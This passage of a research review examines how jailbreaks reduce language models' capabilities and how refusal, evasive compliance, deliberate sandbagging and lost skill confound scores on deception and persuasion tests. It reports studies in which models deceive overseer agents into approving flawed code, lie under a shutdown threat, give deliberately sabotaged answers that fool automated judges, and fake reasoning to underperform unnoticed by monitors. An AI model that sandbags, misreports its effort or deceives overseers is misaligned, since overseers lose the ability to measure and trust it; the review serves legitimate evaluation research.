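Jailbreaks that added more text also tended to cause larger losses. Zhu and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.69 between the average loss and the number of tokens added, tokens being the short pieces into which a model divides text. The correlation was 0.59 among the encodings and 0.72 among the other jailbreaks, so the difference between the two groups doesn't explain the overall correlation. It was strongest on GPQA Diamond, at 0.85, and weakest on CloningScenarios, at 0.41. The median jailbreak added nearly 16,000 tokens to a CloningScenarios question, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that further text makes less difference at such lengths.

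They also tested whether unusual text caused the loss by measuring perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts a piece of text. Perplexity had no significant correlation with the loss, whether or not they controlled for length.

The correlation with length doesn't show that length itself causes the loss, because a longer prompt can also contain more to decode or more instructions to follow. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, isolated the effect of length by inserting irrelevant text between the facts of a problem and the question about them. With the input extended to 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B still copied the relevant text exactly for 970 of 1,000 MMLU questions, but its accuracy fell by 24.2%.

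Accuracy often fell even when the filler was blank space. GPT-4o solved 87.8% of GSM8K problems with no filler and did 7 points worse with either 7,500 or 30,000 tokens of it. The effect varied a lot. Gemini improved by 6 to 9 points on the same problems, while Claude 3.5 fell from 82.2% to 14.6% on MMLU with 30,000 tokens of blank space. That is worse than guessing, which suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer.

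So length alone can reduce performance, at least in these older models. It probably explains only part of the loss from jailbreaks, because the median jailbreak added about 2,200 tokens to a GPQA Diamond question, well short of the 7,500 in the GPT-4o test. An evaluator could measure how much it explains by replacing the jailbreak with neutral text of the same length and comparing the scores.

### An agent test

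The loss was much larger when Zhu and colleagues tested jailbreaks on an agent. Their preliminary test used nine jailbreaks and 30 open-ended biology tasks. The agent worked over many steps, searching for information, delegating work to other agents and combining the results. The agent was a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6, so trained refusals should explain little of the loss.

Without a jailbreak, the agent scored 58.6%. The jailbreaks reduced that score by an average of 40%, to about 35%. The same model reportedly lost only 8–15% on the question tests. One simple encoding reduced the agent's score by 1.7%, while each of the other eight jailbreaks reduced it by at least 10%. The largest loss, 75.6%, came from a prompt built from many examples rather than from an encoding.

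An agent that receives an encoded request normally decodes it once and then works in ordinary language. Zhu and colleagues instead told the agent to keep all its work encoded, which is the kind of reasoning that Guo and colleagues found to be difficult. This difficulty can't explain all of the loss, since the four jailbreaks that didn't use an encoding also caused substantial losses. In one of those cases, the researchers think the jailbreak text displaced the task instructions, so the agent's low score would not mean that it had become less able.

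They give two reasons for caution. First, the agent followed the instruction to stay in the encoding in only 27.5% to 76.5% of its turns, depending on the encoding, so the 40% describes a mixture of encoded and ordinary work. Second, a jailbreak written for single questions can be adapted to an agent in many ways, and a better adaptation might preserve more of the agent's ability.

A helpful-only model lost a large share of its performance on long tasks. Deception games are also long, so an evaluator who measured the capability loss on single questions and used it to correct a game's score could correct far too little.

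### Why the larger LLaMA models did no better

These results seem to conflict with those of Nikolić and colleagues, who found that most jailbreaks reduced capability about as much in LLaMA 3.1 405B as in the 8B version. The studies differ in several ways that could explain the difference in results.

The two studies used different jailbreaks. Nikolić and colleagues' largest losses came from rephrasing attacks, which the Claude study did not include. Rephrasing can drop a number that even a stronger model can't recover, so losses from altered questions would stay about the same as models improve. Greater ability should help most with encodings, which make up two-thirds of the Claude set, because a stronger model may be able to decode a question that a weaker one can't. Some of the LLaMA jailbreaks also caused almost no loss, which left no room for improvement.

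The models also cover different ranges of ability. On biosecurity questions from WMDP, the three LLaMA models scored 69.5%, 79.2% and 82.8% without a jailbreak. Haiku 4.5, the weakest Claude model, scored 82.2% on WMDP Bio. The studies didn't use identical questions or prompts, but the strongest LLaMA model appears about level with the weakest Claude model. The jailbreak tax may stay high up to roughly that level and fall only beyond it, in which case both findings could be right.

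More recent models can also spend longer reasoning, so they can try to work through an encoding before they answer. Maximum thinking effort reduced Opus 4.6's loss on GPQA Diamond from 17% to 6%, but its loss on CloningScenarios rose. The LLaMA 3.1 models had no comparable setting.

The best-of-ten rule probably makes the Claude trend somewhat steeper. For Opus 4.6 at maximum effort, telling the model to decode the text first worked best in 34% of combinations. For Haiku 4.5, simply asking for the answer was most often the best approach, and Zhu and colleagues infer that weaker models can't use the more elaborate prompts. Nikolić and colleagues didn't select the prompt that gave the most accurate answers, so their larger models had no such advantage. But the rule usually changed scores by only several points, and it helped Haiku as well. The average drop was 20.4 points for Haiku 4.5 and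 7.1 for Opus 4.6 at maximum effort, a difference that seems too large for the rule alone to explain.

The different jailbreaks and ranges of ability seem the most likely reasons. Running the rewriting attacks on the Claude models, with the same scoring, would show how much each contributes.

### Other model families

Zhu and colleagues studied only Claude models. They expect the general trends to hold for other model families, but no published study appears to have repeated their comparison on one.

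The closest study, *Jailbreaks for Black-Box Uncertainty Quantification in Large Reasoning Models* (Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues, 2026), used jailbreak-style rewrites to assess how much confidence a model's answers deserve. It rewrote harmless questions in three simple ways, by adding a suffix, obscuring a word or restructuring the question. It tested Qwen3-4B, gpt-oss-20b, DeepSeek-R1-32B and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on three difficult datasets. Average accuracy fell by 0.1, 0.8 and 1.7 points under the three rewrites, and none caused a statistically significant loss for any model on any dataset.

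This is consistent with the finding that uncomplicated jailbreaks reduce the later Claude models' capability only a little. It is weaker evidence on whether stronger models lose less, because the rewrites were mild and there was hardly any loss to compare. Biéchy and colleagues also asked each question ten times and scored the most common answer, which can hide errors. If a rewrite lowered a model's accuracy on a two-option question from 90% to 80%, the majority of ten answers, with ties broken at random, would still be right 98% of the time, compared with 99.9% before. The models' answers did become more varied under the restructured question, by 40% to 103% on a standard measure of spread, so the accuracy of single answers may have fallen more than that of the majority answers.

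## Refusal, evasive compliance and lost skill in one low score

When a jailbroken model gets a maths problem wrong, the usual explanation is that it tried and failed. A failed lie is harder to interpret because the model may have refused to lie, only pretended to try, or been confused by the jailbreak text. Safety training may also have made it worse at lying, or it may never have been good at it. All five lower the deception score, but only the last two mean the model lacks the skill.

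### A test case for each cause

A direct refusal is the easiest of the three causes to recognise. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, asked fifteen models to trick another model into saying a secret codeword. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every game and so scored zero. The simplest way to check whether such a score reflects a lack of skill is to give the model a task that needs similar skill but gives it no reason to refuse. Claude Fable 5.1 was among the top two models on four of five tests of honest persuasion, so its zero is poor evidence that it lacks persuasive skill.

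Evasive compliance takes several forms. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes went along with a role-play jailbreak, staying in character while giving no useful information. A model can also claim that it lacks an ability. In an example on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Claude said it could not draw a demonic puppy with text characters, but said it could draw a person skiing that way. Some evasion is a trained response. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) lists kinds of harmful instruction that call for either refusal or "safe completion", giving only as much help as is safe.

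To count evasive answers, an evaluator needs a rule for what qualifies as an attempt. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) classes an answer as a refusal if it looks helpful but withholds the core of what the user asked for. In a lying task, the equivalent test is whether the text supports the false claim. However, a weak model may fail this test because it can't stay on topic. If it also goes off topic when arguing for something true, the cause is probably lack of skill.

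An evaluator can find out how much skill the jailbreak text removes by adding the text to a task the model already does willingly, such as arguing for a true claim. If the model becomes less persuasive, reluctance is an unlikely explanation.

Testing for damage from safety training requires comparing versions of the model from before and after that training, with no jailbreak in either prompt. Nikolić and colleagues made such a comparison and found no broad harm, but their tests covered general knowledge and maths. A model could keep all its ability in maths and still have become worse at lying, so a deception test would have to compare the two versions on lies that both will tell.

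If a model tries, has no jailbreak in its prompt and does badly both before and after safety training, the remaining explanation is lack of skill. The smallest models in the persuasion study probably come closest to this case. They ranked near the bottom on most of the tests, including tests of honest persuasion where they had nothing to refuse.

### The score as a formula

A simple formula shows how these causes combine:

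S = a × s × (1 − t) + (1 − a) × b

S is the reported score, the share of runs in which the deception succeeds. The attempt rate, a, is the share of runs in which the model tries to deceive as instructed. Direct refusal and evasive compliance both lower a. Willing-model skill, s, is the model's success rate when it is willing to deceive. It describes the model as it now is, so it already includes the effect of any damage from safety training. The jailbreak tax is t, and b is how often a run counts as a success even though the model made no attempt.

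In an invented example, s = 0.60, t = 0.25, a = 0.70 and b = 0.10. Over 1,000 games, the model attempts to deceive in 700 and wins 45% of them, or 315. It makes no attempt in the other 300 but still wins 30 of them, so the reported score is 34.5%.

An evaluator who notices the non-attempts might drop them, which raises the score to 315 out of 700, or 45%. This is a better estimate but still well short of 60%, because every remaining game has the jailbreak in its prompt. Removing the tax but keeping the non-attempts would also give 45%. Either correction adds 10.5 points if made first and 15 if made second, so there is no single way to divide the 25.5-point shortfall between reluctance and the tax.

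Quite different models can get the same score. The numbers in this table are also invented, with b at 0.10 throughout.

| Main cause of the low score | Attempt rate | Willing-model skill | Jailbreak tax | Reported score | Score without non-attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctance and tax | 70% | 60% | 25% | 34.5% | 45% |
| Reluctance only | 49% | 60% | 0% | 34.5% | 60% |
| Tax only | 100% | 60% | 42.5% | 34.5% | 34.5% |
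| Lack of skill | 100% | 34.5% | 0% | 34.5% | 34.5% |

The top two rows could describe one model with and without a jailbreak. The jailbreak raises the attempt rate from 49% to 70%, but the resulting capability loss exactly cancels the gain. An evaluator comparing only the scores would conclude that the jailbreak had no effect, and might also conclude that reluctance had never been a problem. Even an evaluator who counted the attempts could not tell the bottom two rows apart. Only a test without the jailbreak text could distinguish them.

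The value of b depends heavily on the task. It should be close to zero if success means getting someone to repeat a false statement, but it can be high in Among Us, where an impostor can win by hiding. If b is higher than s × (1 − t), a model that attempts more deception will win less often, and the evaluator could mistake a successful jailbreak for a counterproductive one.

The formula simplifies by treating an attempt as all or nothing, so a half-hearted lie has to count as either a full attempt or none. It also assumes that runs where the model attempts to deceive are no easier than the rest.

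### Nine persuasion tests

Dementaviciute and colleagues show how much reluctance alone can distort such scores. They adapted nine published persuasion tests and ran each on the same fifteen models. They left out social deduction games because a model's result in them depends on which other models are playing. GPT-4.1-mini played the target wherever a test needed one, and GPT-4o was the judge. The tests used ordinary instructions and no jailbreaks, so t is zero throughout.

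The last column of the table is the rank correlation between the models' scores on each test and their general ability, which the researchers measured with a knowledge test and an instruction-following test.

| Test | What the model had to do | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective Opinion | Increase the target's support for a social or political claim | 0.90 |
| Rationale | Justify recommending one argument over another | 0.65 |
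| Reduce Meat | Persuade a simulated person to eat less meat | 0.63 |
| Rewrite Text | Make a text by a human author more persuasive | 0.58 |
| MakeMeSay | Get the target to say a codeword without noticing | 0.58 |
| Benign Request | Talk a resisting target into a harmless request | 0.50 |
| MakeMePay | Play a con artist and obtain a donation | −0.04 |
| False Claim | Convince the target of a false fact | −0.57 |
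| Mislead Debate | Argue for a wrong answer in a three-way debate | Not calculated |

The researchers count MakeMeSay, MakeMePay, False Claim and Mislead Debate as manipulative and the other five as rational persuasion. They left Mislead Debate out of most of the analysis because its scores were too unreliable, probably due to a limit on message length.

The remaining eight tests agreed only weakly about which models were most persuasive, with an average rank correlation of 0.25. Correcting for random noise raised this to 0.29. Among the five strongest models, which matter most for safety decisions, the average correlation was zero.

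Part of the disagreement between the tests came from refusals. There is no standard way to score them, and five of the seven academic studies behind the tests don't mention them. Dementaviciute and colleagues first scored each refusal as zero, which describes the model as its users would find it. They then excluded refusals, which comes closer to describing the model when it is willing to do the task. Agreement between the tests rose from 0.25 to 0.34. Most of the rise came from the codeword games that Claude Fable 5.1 had refused, and nearly all the rest came from MakeMePay, where Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B refused almost every time. Excluding refusals leaves Claude Fable 5.1 with no score on the codeword game, so its skill at the game remains unknown.

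These figures cover only direct refusals, which the researchers detected from provider signals, common refusal phrases and explicit declines in a model's first message. They examined evasive compliance in one test, False Claim. Each model received 120 questions, each with a false answer, and had to write one paragraph of misleading evidence for that answer using each of eleven persuasion strategies, for a total of 1,320 paragraphs. GPT-4.1-mini read each paragraph before answering the question, and the score was the share of its replies that contained the false answer.

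GPT-5.6 Sol rarely refused outright, but it corrected the false claim in 64% of its paragraphs. When it did argue for the claim, it succeeded 91% of the time. If its corrections never misled the reader, b is zero and the formula gives a score of about 0.36 × 0.91, or 33%. Excluding direct refusals would barely change that figure, because there were so few.

Across the fifteen models, the share of paragraphs in which the model declined, openly or by evasion, ranged from 12% for EXAONE 4.0.1 32B to 84% for Claude Fable 5.1. This share largely determined the ranking, and its correlation with the score was −0.81. More capable models declined more often, which explains why ability and success were negatively correlated on this test. A reader could wrongly conclude from the scores that models become worse at spreading falsehoods as they improve. When the researchers scored only the paragraphs that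 supported the claim, the test's average agreement with the other tests rose from −0.26 to 0.38.

### What the 91% can tell an evaluator

On the paragraphs that argued for the false claim, the median model succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 91% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol chose to argue in 36% of its paragraphs, and those may have been the easiest, so 91% may overstate how well it would do if it were willing to argue every time.

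Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a test asks two equally skilled models to argue for 100 false claims, 50 about obscure facts and 50 about well-known ones. Each model can mislead the reader 90% of the time about the obscure facts and 40% of the time about the well-known ones. If one model argues for all 100 claims, it succeeds 65% of the time. If the other argues for only 36, all about obscure facts, it succeeds 90% of the time. This 25-point gap comes entirely from which claims the second model was willing to argue for, though it could be mistaken for a large difference in skill.

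GPT-5.6 Sol might have chosen this way if it was more willing to invent evidence about things that few people know or care about. It might also have done the opposite, for example by declining where a lie would have been convincing enough to do harm. If it had argued in every paragraph, its overall success rate could have been anywhere from 33% (if every extra attempt had failed) to 97% (if every one had worked).

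Dementaviciute and colleagues found that the models that declined most tended to persuade best when they did try. Greater skill would explain this, since the more capable models declined more often. Selection would also explain it, since a model that declines most of the time may be attempting only the easier cases. The better agreement with the other tests suggests that skill is at least part of the explanation, because those tests include honest tasks that models rarely refuse.

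The labelling may also have inflated the success rates. GPT-4.1-mini labelled whether each paragraph supported the false claim, and it was also the reader the paragraph was meant to convince. If it misread an ambiguous paragraph as supporting the claim, it would count the paragraph as an attempt and also be more likely to give the false answer. Using a different model to label the paragraphs would avoid this.

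An evaluator could reduce the selection problem by comparing models only on question-strategy combinations that both models argued. This would show whether GPT-5.6 Sol beats the median model on the same material, but not how it would do on the claims it always corrects. To estimate the effect of attempting, the evaluator would need a way to change how often the model attempts, as well as further assumptions.

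### Answers that are wrong on purpose

When a model's paragraph corrects a false claim, readers can see that the model didn't do as it was told. Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, studied a less visible form of evasive compliance, in which some models answer a harmful request with something that sounds harmful but contains deliberate errors that make it useless. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude not to do this, and instead to either help as well as it can or make clear that it is holding back. Openly correcting a false claim is consistent with that instruction.

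According to a summary on Paper Notes, Panfilov and colleagues told more than 80 models that a harmful request forced them to give up honesty, helpfulness or harmlessness. The prompt gave an example of each choice, and the model had to pick one before answering. Many models chose to give up honesty, but in no clear pattern. Grok 3 rarely did so, while Grok 3 mini and Grok 4 often did. Across 41 models, the correlation between this choice and general ability was only 0.21 and not statistically significant. Because the prompt offered dishonesty as an option, the experiment doesn't show how often models would think of it themselves.

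When researchers told models to write convincing but flawed answers, the more capable models were better at getting automated judges to score these answers as successful jailbreaks. All eight judges were vulnerable, including StrongREJECT, which Souly and colleagues designed to score useless answers low. The judges' scores can therefore fail to separate sabotaged instructions from working ones.

Scoring with an answer key leads to the opposite mistake, because a sabotaged answer is marked wrong and the jailbreak tax formula counts it as lost capability. Panfilov and colleagues used EvilMath, a set of maths problems reworded around harmful topics, to produce deliberate errors that they could check. (Nikolić co-wrote both this study and *The Jailbreak Tax*.) Paper Notes reports that models got about 52% of the problems wrong because of the harmful wording. This fell to 5% when the researchers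 steered the models' activations away from dishonesty, so the models could still solve most of the problems they had been getting wrong. Because the study was designed to produce deliberate errors, it doesn't show that errors under ordinary jailbreaks are deliberate.

Even moderate sabotage could account for a substantial tax. In the invented example, 45% of attempts succeeded instead of 60%, which gave a tax of 25%. Suppose instead that the jailbreak did no damage, but the model deliberately spoiled 30% of its apparent attempts, and only 10% of those succeeded. The success rate would still be 0.70 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 45%, so the evaluator would report a tax of 25% although the model had lost no skill.

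Whether a low score reflects lost skill or withheld effort affects how an evaluator should correct it. Adding the jailbreak to a harmless control task would show how much the text itself impairs the model, but the model would have no reason to withhold effort there. If withheld effort caused part of the performance drop on the real task, a correction based on the control task would be too small.

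### Telling withheld effort from lost skill

Much of the score drop measured under jailbreaks is probably lost skill rather than withheld effort. The models in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* had little reason to hold back, since the biology questions were harmless and the agent was a helpful-only model. Models that withhold effort would also tend to do so most when a prompt looks most like an attack. A further test on Sonnet 4.5 compared 135 automatically generated prefixes that Anthropic's safety classifier rated as more or less suspicious. The classifier's score had almost no correlation with the loss (−0.07), although these prefixes caused little loss overall.

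A jailbreak that overcomes a real refusal is different, because the model may still withhold effort on a task it had refused. Claude 3.5 Haiku's jailbreak tax of up to 26% on EvilMath is therefore the published figure most likely to include withheld effort. Withheld effort may also lower a deception score when the model agrees to lie only after a jailbreak.

An evaluator could test for withheld effort by varying how objectionable the lie is while keeping the jailbreak and the difficulty the same. Bluffing about a hand of cards and deceiving someone out of their savings might require similar skill, but the model would probably withhold effort only on the second. If the jailbreak lowers performance equally on both tasks, its text is the likely cause. A much larger drop on the fraud task would suggest withheld effort, though it could also mean that the fraud task was harder.

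A model's written reasoning may reveal a plan to fail. Paper Notes reports that models reading this reasoning detected deliberate errors on EvilMath about as well as a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations. But the reasoning can be misleading. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) cites research by Li and colleagues in which frontier models made up false reasoning and underperformed without alerting a monitor 16–36% of the time.

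Probes avoid that problem. According to Paper Notes, they flagged more than 99% of fake answers to harmful requests and fewer than 5% of ordinary answers. They would be harder to use in a deception test, where a model that is doing its best is also being dishonest. A probe for dishonesty would respond to both skilful lies and deliberately bad ones, so the evaluator would need a probe that can distinguish misleading the other players from misleading the evaluator. Existing detectors may not manage this. Both Anthropic and *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) note, in reviewing earlier work, that detectors transfer poorly from one kind of lie to another.

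Another approach is to change the model and see whether its performance improves. Tice and colleagues added random noise to models' weights, work that *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* also describes. Noise usually makes a model worse, but it can improve the performance of a model that is holding back, because it disrupts the mechanism for underperforming more than the skill.

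Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested several such methods in a contest between two teams. One team trained five models, two of which sandbagged, or concealed their true capabilities, by underperforming unless a password appeared in the prompt. The other team had to identify those two. Using transcripts, prompting and probes, it classified only one model correctly and wrongly flagged all three normal models, which the first team had given odd habits such as overusing double negatives. The transcripts were little help because the sandbagging models had learned to imitate the mistakes of a weaker model.

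Further training was more effective. Training on a single correct example of the task restored every sandbagging model to full performance. It sometimes improved the normal models too, so the second team still classified only two of the five correctly. An evaluator who saw a jailbroken model improve after training on one example of a good lie would not know whether the example had removed the model's reluctance or taught it a skill. The method may also work less well outside the contest. Taylor and colleagues warn that models with a password may be easier to restore than models that underperform for reasons of their own, and they tested only tasks with clear right answers.

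They also found that training models not to refuse did not remove the hidden underperformance. They suggest that such training could even cause it, if it targets only explicit refusals and the model learns to comply badly instead. A helpful-only model might then agree to every request to lie but still not lie as well as it could. If so, using it as the baseline would underestimate a willing model's skill and make the measured tax too low.

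## Whether the loss carries over to lying and bluffing

Most of the measured losses come from quizzes, maths problems and research tasks, where the model is trying to be right. To conclude that a jailbroken model's deception score understates its skill, an evaluator has to accept four premises:

1. The model will not deceive without a jailbreak.
2. The jailbreak lowers the model's performance.
3. The loss found on quizzes and maths also occurs in deception.
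4. Nothing in the prompt raises the score enough to offset the loss.

If all four are true, the deception score is too low. But the first is false for many models, the size of the capability loss varies greatly, and there is hardly any direct evidence that the loss occurs in deception.

### Models that deceive without a jailbreak

In Four Bridges, one player knows which room is bad. Casey and colleagues' eight models all deceived at least sometimes in this game, in 73% of runs on average. The only goal in the prompt was to "maximize your apple score". A player earned two apples for having a good room alone, earned one for sharing it with one other player, and lost one for being in the bad room. The informed player could earn the full two apples honestly, by warning the others and agreeing on who would go where.

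So models will deceive without a jailbreak, but this is weaker evidence that they will lie. The informed player usually either suggested that someone else take the bad room or kept quiet while another player chose it. Claude Opus 5 made such a suggestion in 90% of its runs. Casey and colleagues put only one of the 392 runs in their category for false statements. Some models may also have treated the information as confidential, since the prompt labelled it private. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote in its private notes that revealing the information might be against the rules, although no rule forbade it.

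Outright lies became more common when the other players had a reason to ask. In one variation, all players learned from an added sentence that one of them knew which room was bad. Deception fell sharply in six of the eight models, but the number of runs with false statements rose from 1 to 42. In 39 of those 42 runs, the informed player denied having the information.

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tested 38 models in a game where a hidden faction leader wins by getting elected president. Each model reads a scripted history in which it is that leader and the other players demand to know which side it is on. It then has to give a speech. All 38 lied at least once.

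Lying at least once is a low bar. The number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30, and a model that lies only 20% of the time has an 89% chance of lying at least once in ten trials. Grok 3 lied in two of its ten trials. The prompt also pushed hard towards lying by telling the model to play "ruthlessly to win" and that lying was illegal but nobody could detect it. This is still closer to a role instruction than to a jailbreak, because the researchers wanted to make lying the best strategy, not to overcome a refusal. The test ends with the model's speech, before anyone votes, so it measures whether the model is willing to lie, not whether the lie succeeds.

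In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) had models choose an object from a short list and answer yes-or-no questions about it. They then copied the conversation several times and asked about a different object in each copy. A model that said no in every copy must have denied its own choice. No model did this under the plain rules. When the prompt included a sentence saying that losing would mean being shut down, Qwen-3-235B did it in 42.0% of games and Gemini-2.5-Flash in 26.7%, while GPT-4o never did. Such a threat would count as a jailbreak if an evaluator added it because a model would not otherwise deceive. It seems to have done little damage to the models' capabilities, since almost every game remained valid.

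Some of what researchers count as lying may not be deliberate. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), what agents did differed from what they had said they would do next 44% of the time when they had no permission to lie and 65% of the time when they had it. These figures also include any agents that changed their minds. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) found that most models broke public promises without recognising it.

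*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a jailbreak is often unnecessary, because it measured whether the deception worked. One agent asked an overseer agent to approve something that the overseer had grounds to reject, such as code with a security flaw. A plain instruction to deceive raised the approval rate by 31 percentage points across all runs, and by 36 points when counting only runs in which the agent attempted deception and followed its other instructions.

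Part of this rise may come from extra chances, because agents told to deceive could keep arguing after a rejection, while baseline runs ended at the overseer's first decision. But agents told to persuade without lying had the same extra chances and gained only 18 to 19 points, so lying seems to have added at least 12 points.

Other models do hold back. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) told four recent models to argue for conspiracy theories and allowed them to invent evidence. Three mostly complied, but GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every codeword game in the persuasion tests, although the closely related Claude Fable 5 deceived in every run of Four Bridges. Whether an evaluator needs a jailbreak therefore depends on the task as well as the model.

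Whether the loss carries over also depends on whether the evaluator has told the model to deceive. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports that models that readily follow an instruction to deceive don't necessarily deceive when they have only an incentive. GPT-5.6 Terra, which deceived in 6% of its Four Bridges runs, might lie readily if asked. An evaluator should try a plain instruction first, since the resulting score wouldn't be affected by capability loss from jailbreaking.

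### How much loss there is to carry over

When a jailbreak is necessary, it can reduce a model's accuracy on other tasks by anywhere from almost nothing to more than 90%, as Nikolić and colleagues found. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, role-play and injected instructions generally reduced the stronger Claude models' accuracy by less than 10%. An evaluator who uses one of these light jailbreaks on a strong model may see little loss, unless jailbreaks impair lying more than they impair question answering.

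There are some reasons to think the loss carries over to lying and bluffing. Smith and colleagues point out that a deceiver has to work out what the target cannot check and keep a false story consistent. A killer in Hoodwinked who claims to have been in the kitchen needs to know that nobody else was there, and must not say two rounds later that they were in the hallway. This kind of reasoning is closer to the reasoning-heavy questions on which jailbreaks did more damage, and to the long agent tasks on which they removed 40% of a model's score on average.

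Small errors can also add up over a long game. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a killer makes 12 statements and loses if any of them contradicts the known facts. If each statement has a 2% chance of contradicting them, the killer gets through the game 78% of the time. If a jailbreak raises that chance to 5%, this falls to 54%. A test of single statements would show a loss of about 3%, but the loss over the game is 31%. Real opponents miss some contradictions and forgive others, so the true effect would probably be smaller.

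A jailbreak might also change how the model sounds, which doesn't matter in a multiple-choice test. In *Tells of a Lying Machine*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) analysed 150 games of Werewolf and found that wolves used more language of certainty and more language of uncertainty than villagers did. Five language models acting as judges identified the speaker's role with 61% to 70% accuracy.

Wolves also have different information and aims, which could explain the difference. So Cui and colleagues gave six models a wolf's identity but a villager's goal, and kept the public conversation the same. The wolf identity alone made the models sound more certain and more emotional. If one line about a role can change a model's style, a page of jailbreak text might too, and attentive opponents could notice, though nobody seems to have tested this.

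Other features of deception tests should make the loss smaller. A quiz question has one right answer, but many different lies may work. Messages in these games are often short, so the model has less to get wrong.

The score falls less against weak opponents, even if the model has lost just as much skill, because a trusting target may believe even a poor lie. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* found that a target's initial trust had little effect on how often models lied but a strong effect on whether the lies succeeded.

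Costa and Vicente's formula for Mafia shows how large this effect could be. In the formula, v is how strongly the villager responds to differences in skill. Suppose the mafioso is one unit more skilled than the detective and a jailbreak removes half a unit. The mafioso's win rate falls from 73% to 62% with a villager who responds strongly to skill (v = 1), but only from 55% to 52% with one who mostly guesses (v = 0.2). An evaluator who used only the second villager could easily mistake the drop for noise and conclude that the jailbreak had not reduced the mafioso's skill.

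### What the vague impostors might mean

It can be hard to tell why a deception score is low. In Milkowski and Weninger's 1,100 games of Among Us, the deceptive remarks were mostly equivocation, or vague talk, which had no clear link with winning. The agents had only ordinary role instructions, so the jailbreak tax can't be the cause. If the researchers had used a jailbreak, though, the tax would have looked like a natural explanation for the same result.

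Their explanation, that safety training discourages plain lies more than vagueness, is untested because they didn't compare the model with a version that had no safety training. Llama 3.2 may also have been unable to invent a convincing alibi. Equivocation was the most common label even for crewmates, who had far less to hide, so some of it may just be how this model talks in meetings.

The other players may also have given the impostors little reason to lie. In *Trilemma* (2026), agents divided up tasks, and some had a private motive for avoiding one. When another agent stopped pressing these agents for their reasons, the share making false claims fell from 30% to 13%, while the share misdirecting without a false claim rose from 41% to 52%. About as many agents deceived in total. Counting only false claims would have shown a large drop in deception, when most of the change was in how the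 agents deceived.

The game itself may explain why equivocation brought little advantage. Impostors won most games, the number of impostors affected the result far more than how much anyone said, and every opponent was a copy of the same model. In another version of Among Us, however, the honesty steering in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* sharply cut the impostors' win rate, so winning there depended heavily on their willingness to deceive.

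The lack of a link between equivocation and winning could also be misleading. Impostors under suspicion probably equivocate more, and they are also more likely to lose. Equivocation could therefore help them and still show no correlation with winning. Milkowski and Weninger found that equivocation rose with the number of players voted out, which fits this explanation. But games with more votes also have more meetings, and therefore more remarks of every kind.

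A model can avoid falsehoods and still be good at deception. Costello and colleagues had people talk to GPT-4o about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. When the model had permission to lie, it raised belief in the theory by 11.5 points on a 100-point scale even in the quarter of conversations where its claims were most accurate. It selected true facts that suggested a false conclusion. The vague impostors may have lacked skill, but their low rate of falsehoods doesn't establish that.

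### The nearest tests of a jailbreak's effect

No published study appears to have scored the same deception game with and without a jailbreak in the prompt, so the idea that the loss carries over to lying is an inference.

Costello and colleagues come closest to testing whether the loss carries over to lying. People talked to the standard version of GPT-4o in one experiment and, in another, to a version with almost all its safeguards removed by further training. Both versions tried to promote the conspiracy theory in 97% of the relevant conversations. The jailbroken version raised belief by 13.6 points and the standard version by 11.9, an estimated difference of 1.7 points (95% confidence interval −0.4 to 3.9). Any loss from the jailbreak was therefore probably small, no more than about 3% of the standard model's effect.

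This is encouraging for evaluators who want to remove safeguards by training, but it is weak evidence about jailbreak prompts, because the jailbroken model had no extra text to read or decode. The standard model was already willing, so the comparison also doesn't test what happens when a jailbreak overcomes a refusal. The researchers recruited the two groups of participants separately, which makes the comparison less reliable than one within a single experiment. Persuading one person in a short conversation is also easier in some ways than keeping up an alibi against several suspicious players.

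*Fig* (2026) has a more suitable design but too little data. It compared multi-agent games altered to bring out a particular behaviour with matched, unaltered games. For deception, the alterations raised the attempt rate by an estimated 5.9 points and the success rate by 1.7. The confidence interval for the change in success rate ran from −12.3 to 13.0, so the alterations could have caused a substantial loss or gain. They also changed the game rather than jailbreaking the model. The same paired design, with a jailbreak as the only change and many more runs, would test whether the capability loss carries over to deception.

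### When the prompt helps the liar

A jailbreak prompt can raise a deception score by including instructions on how to deceive. For instance, a con artist persona prompt might include the tactic of gaining the target's trust before asking for anything. The score would then partly reflect the prompt writer's skill.

Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) show in *Evolving Deception* how much tactics in a prompt might matter. Their agents bid for contracts from a client who could see only their public claims, not their true abilities. After one session, each agent reviewed it and rewrote its own instructions. With deception permitted, the win rate of Alibaba's Qwen3-Max rose from 12% to 56%, although the model hadn't changed. The agent had also seen its opponent's moves, so a persona written in advance would probably help less.

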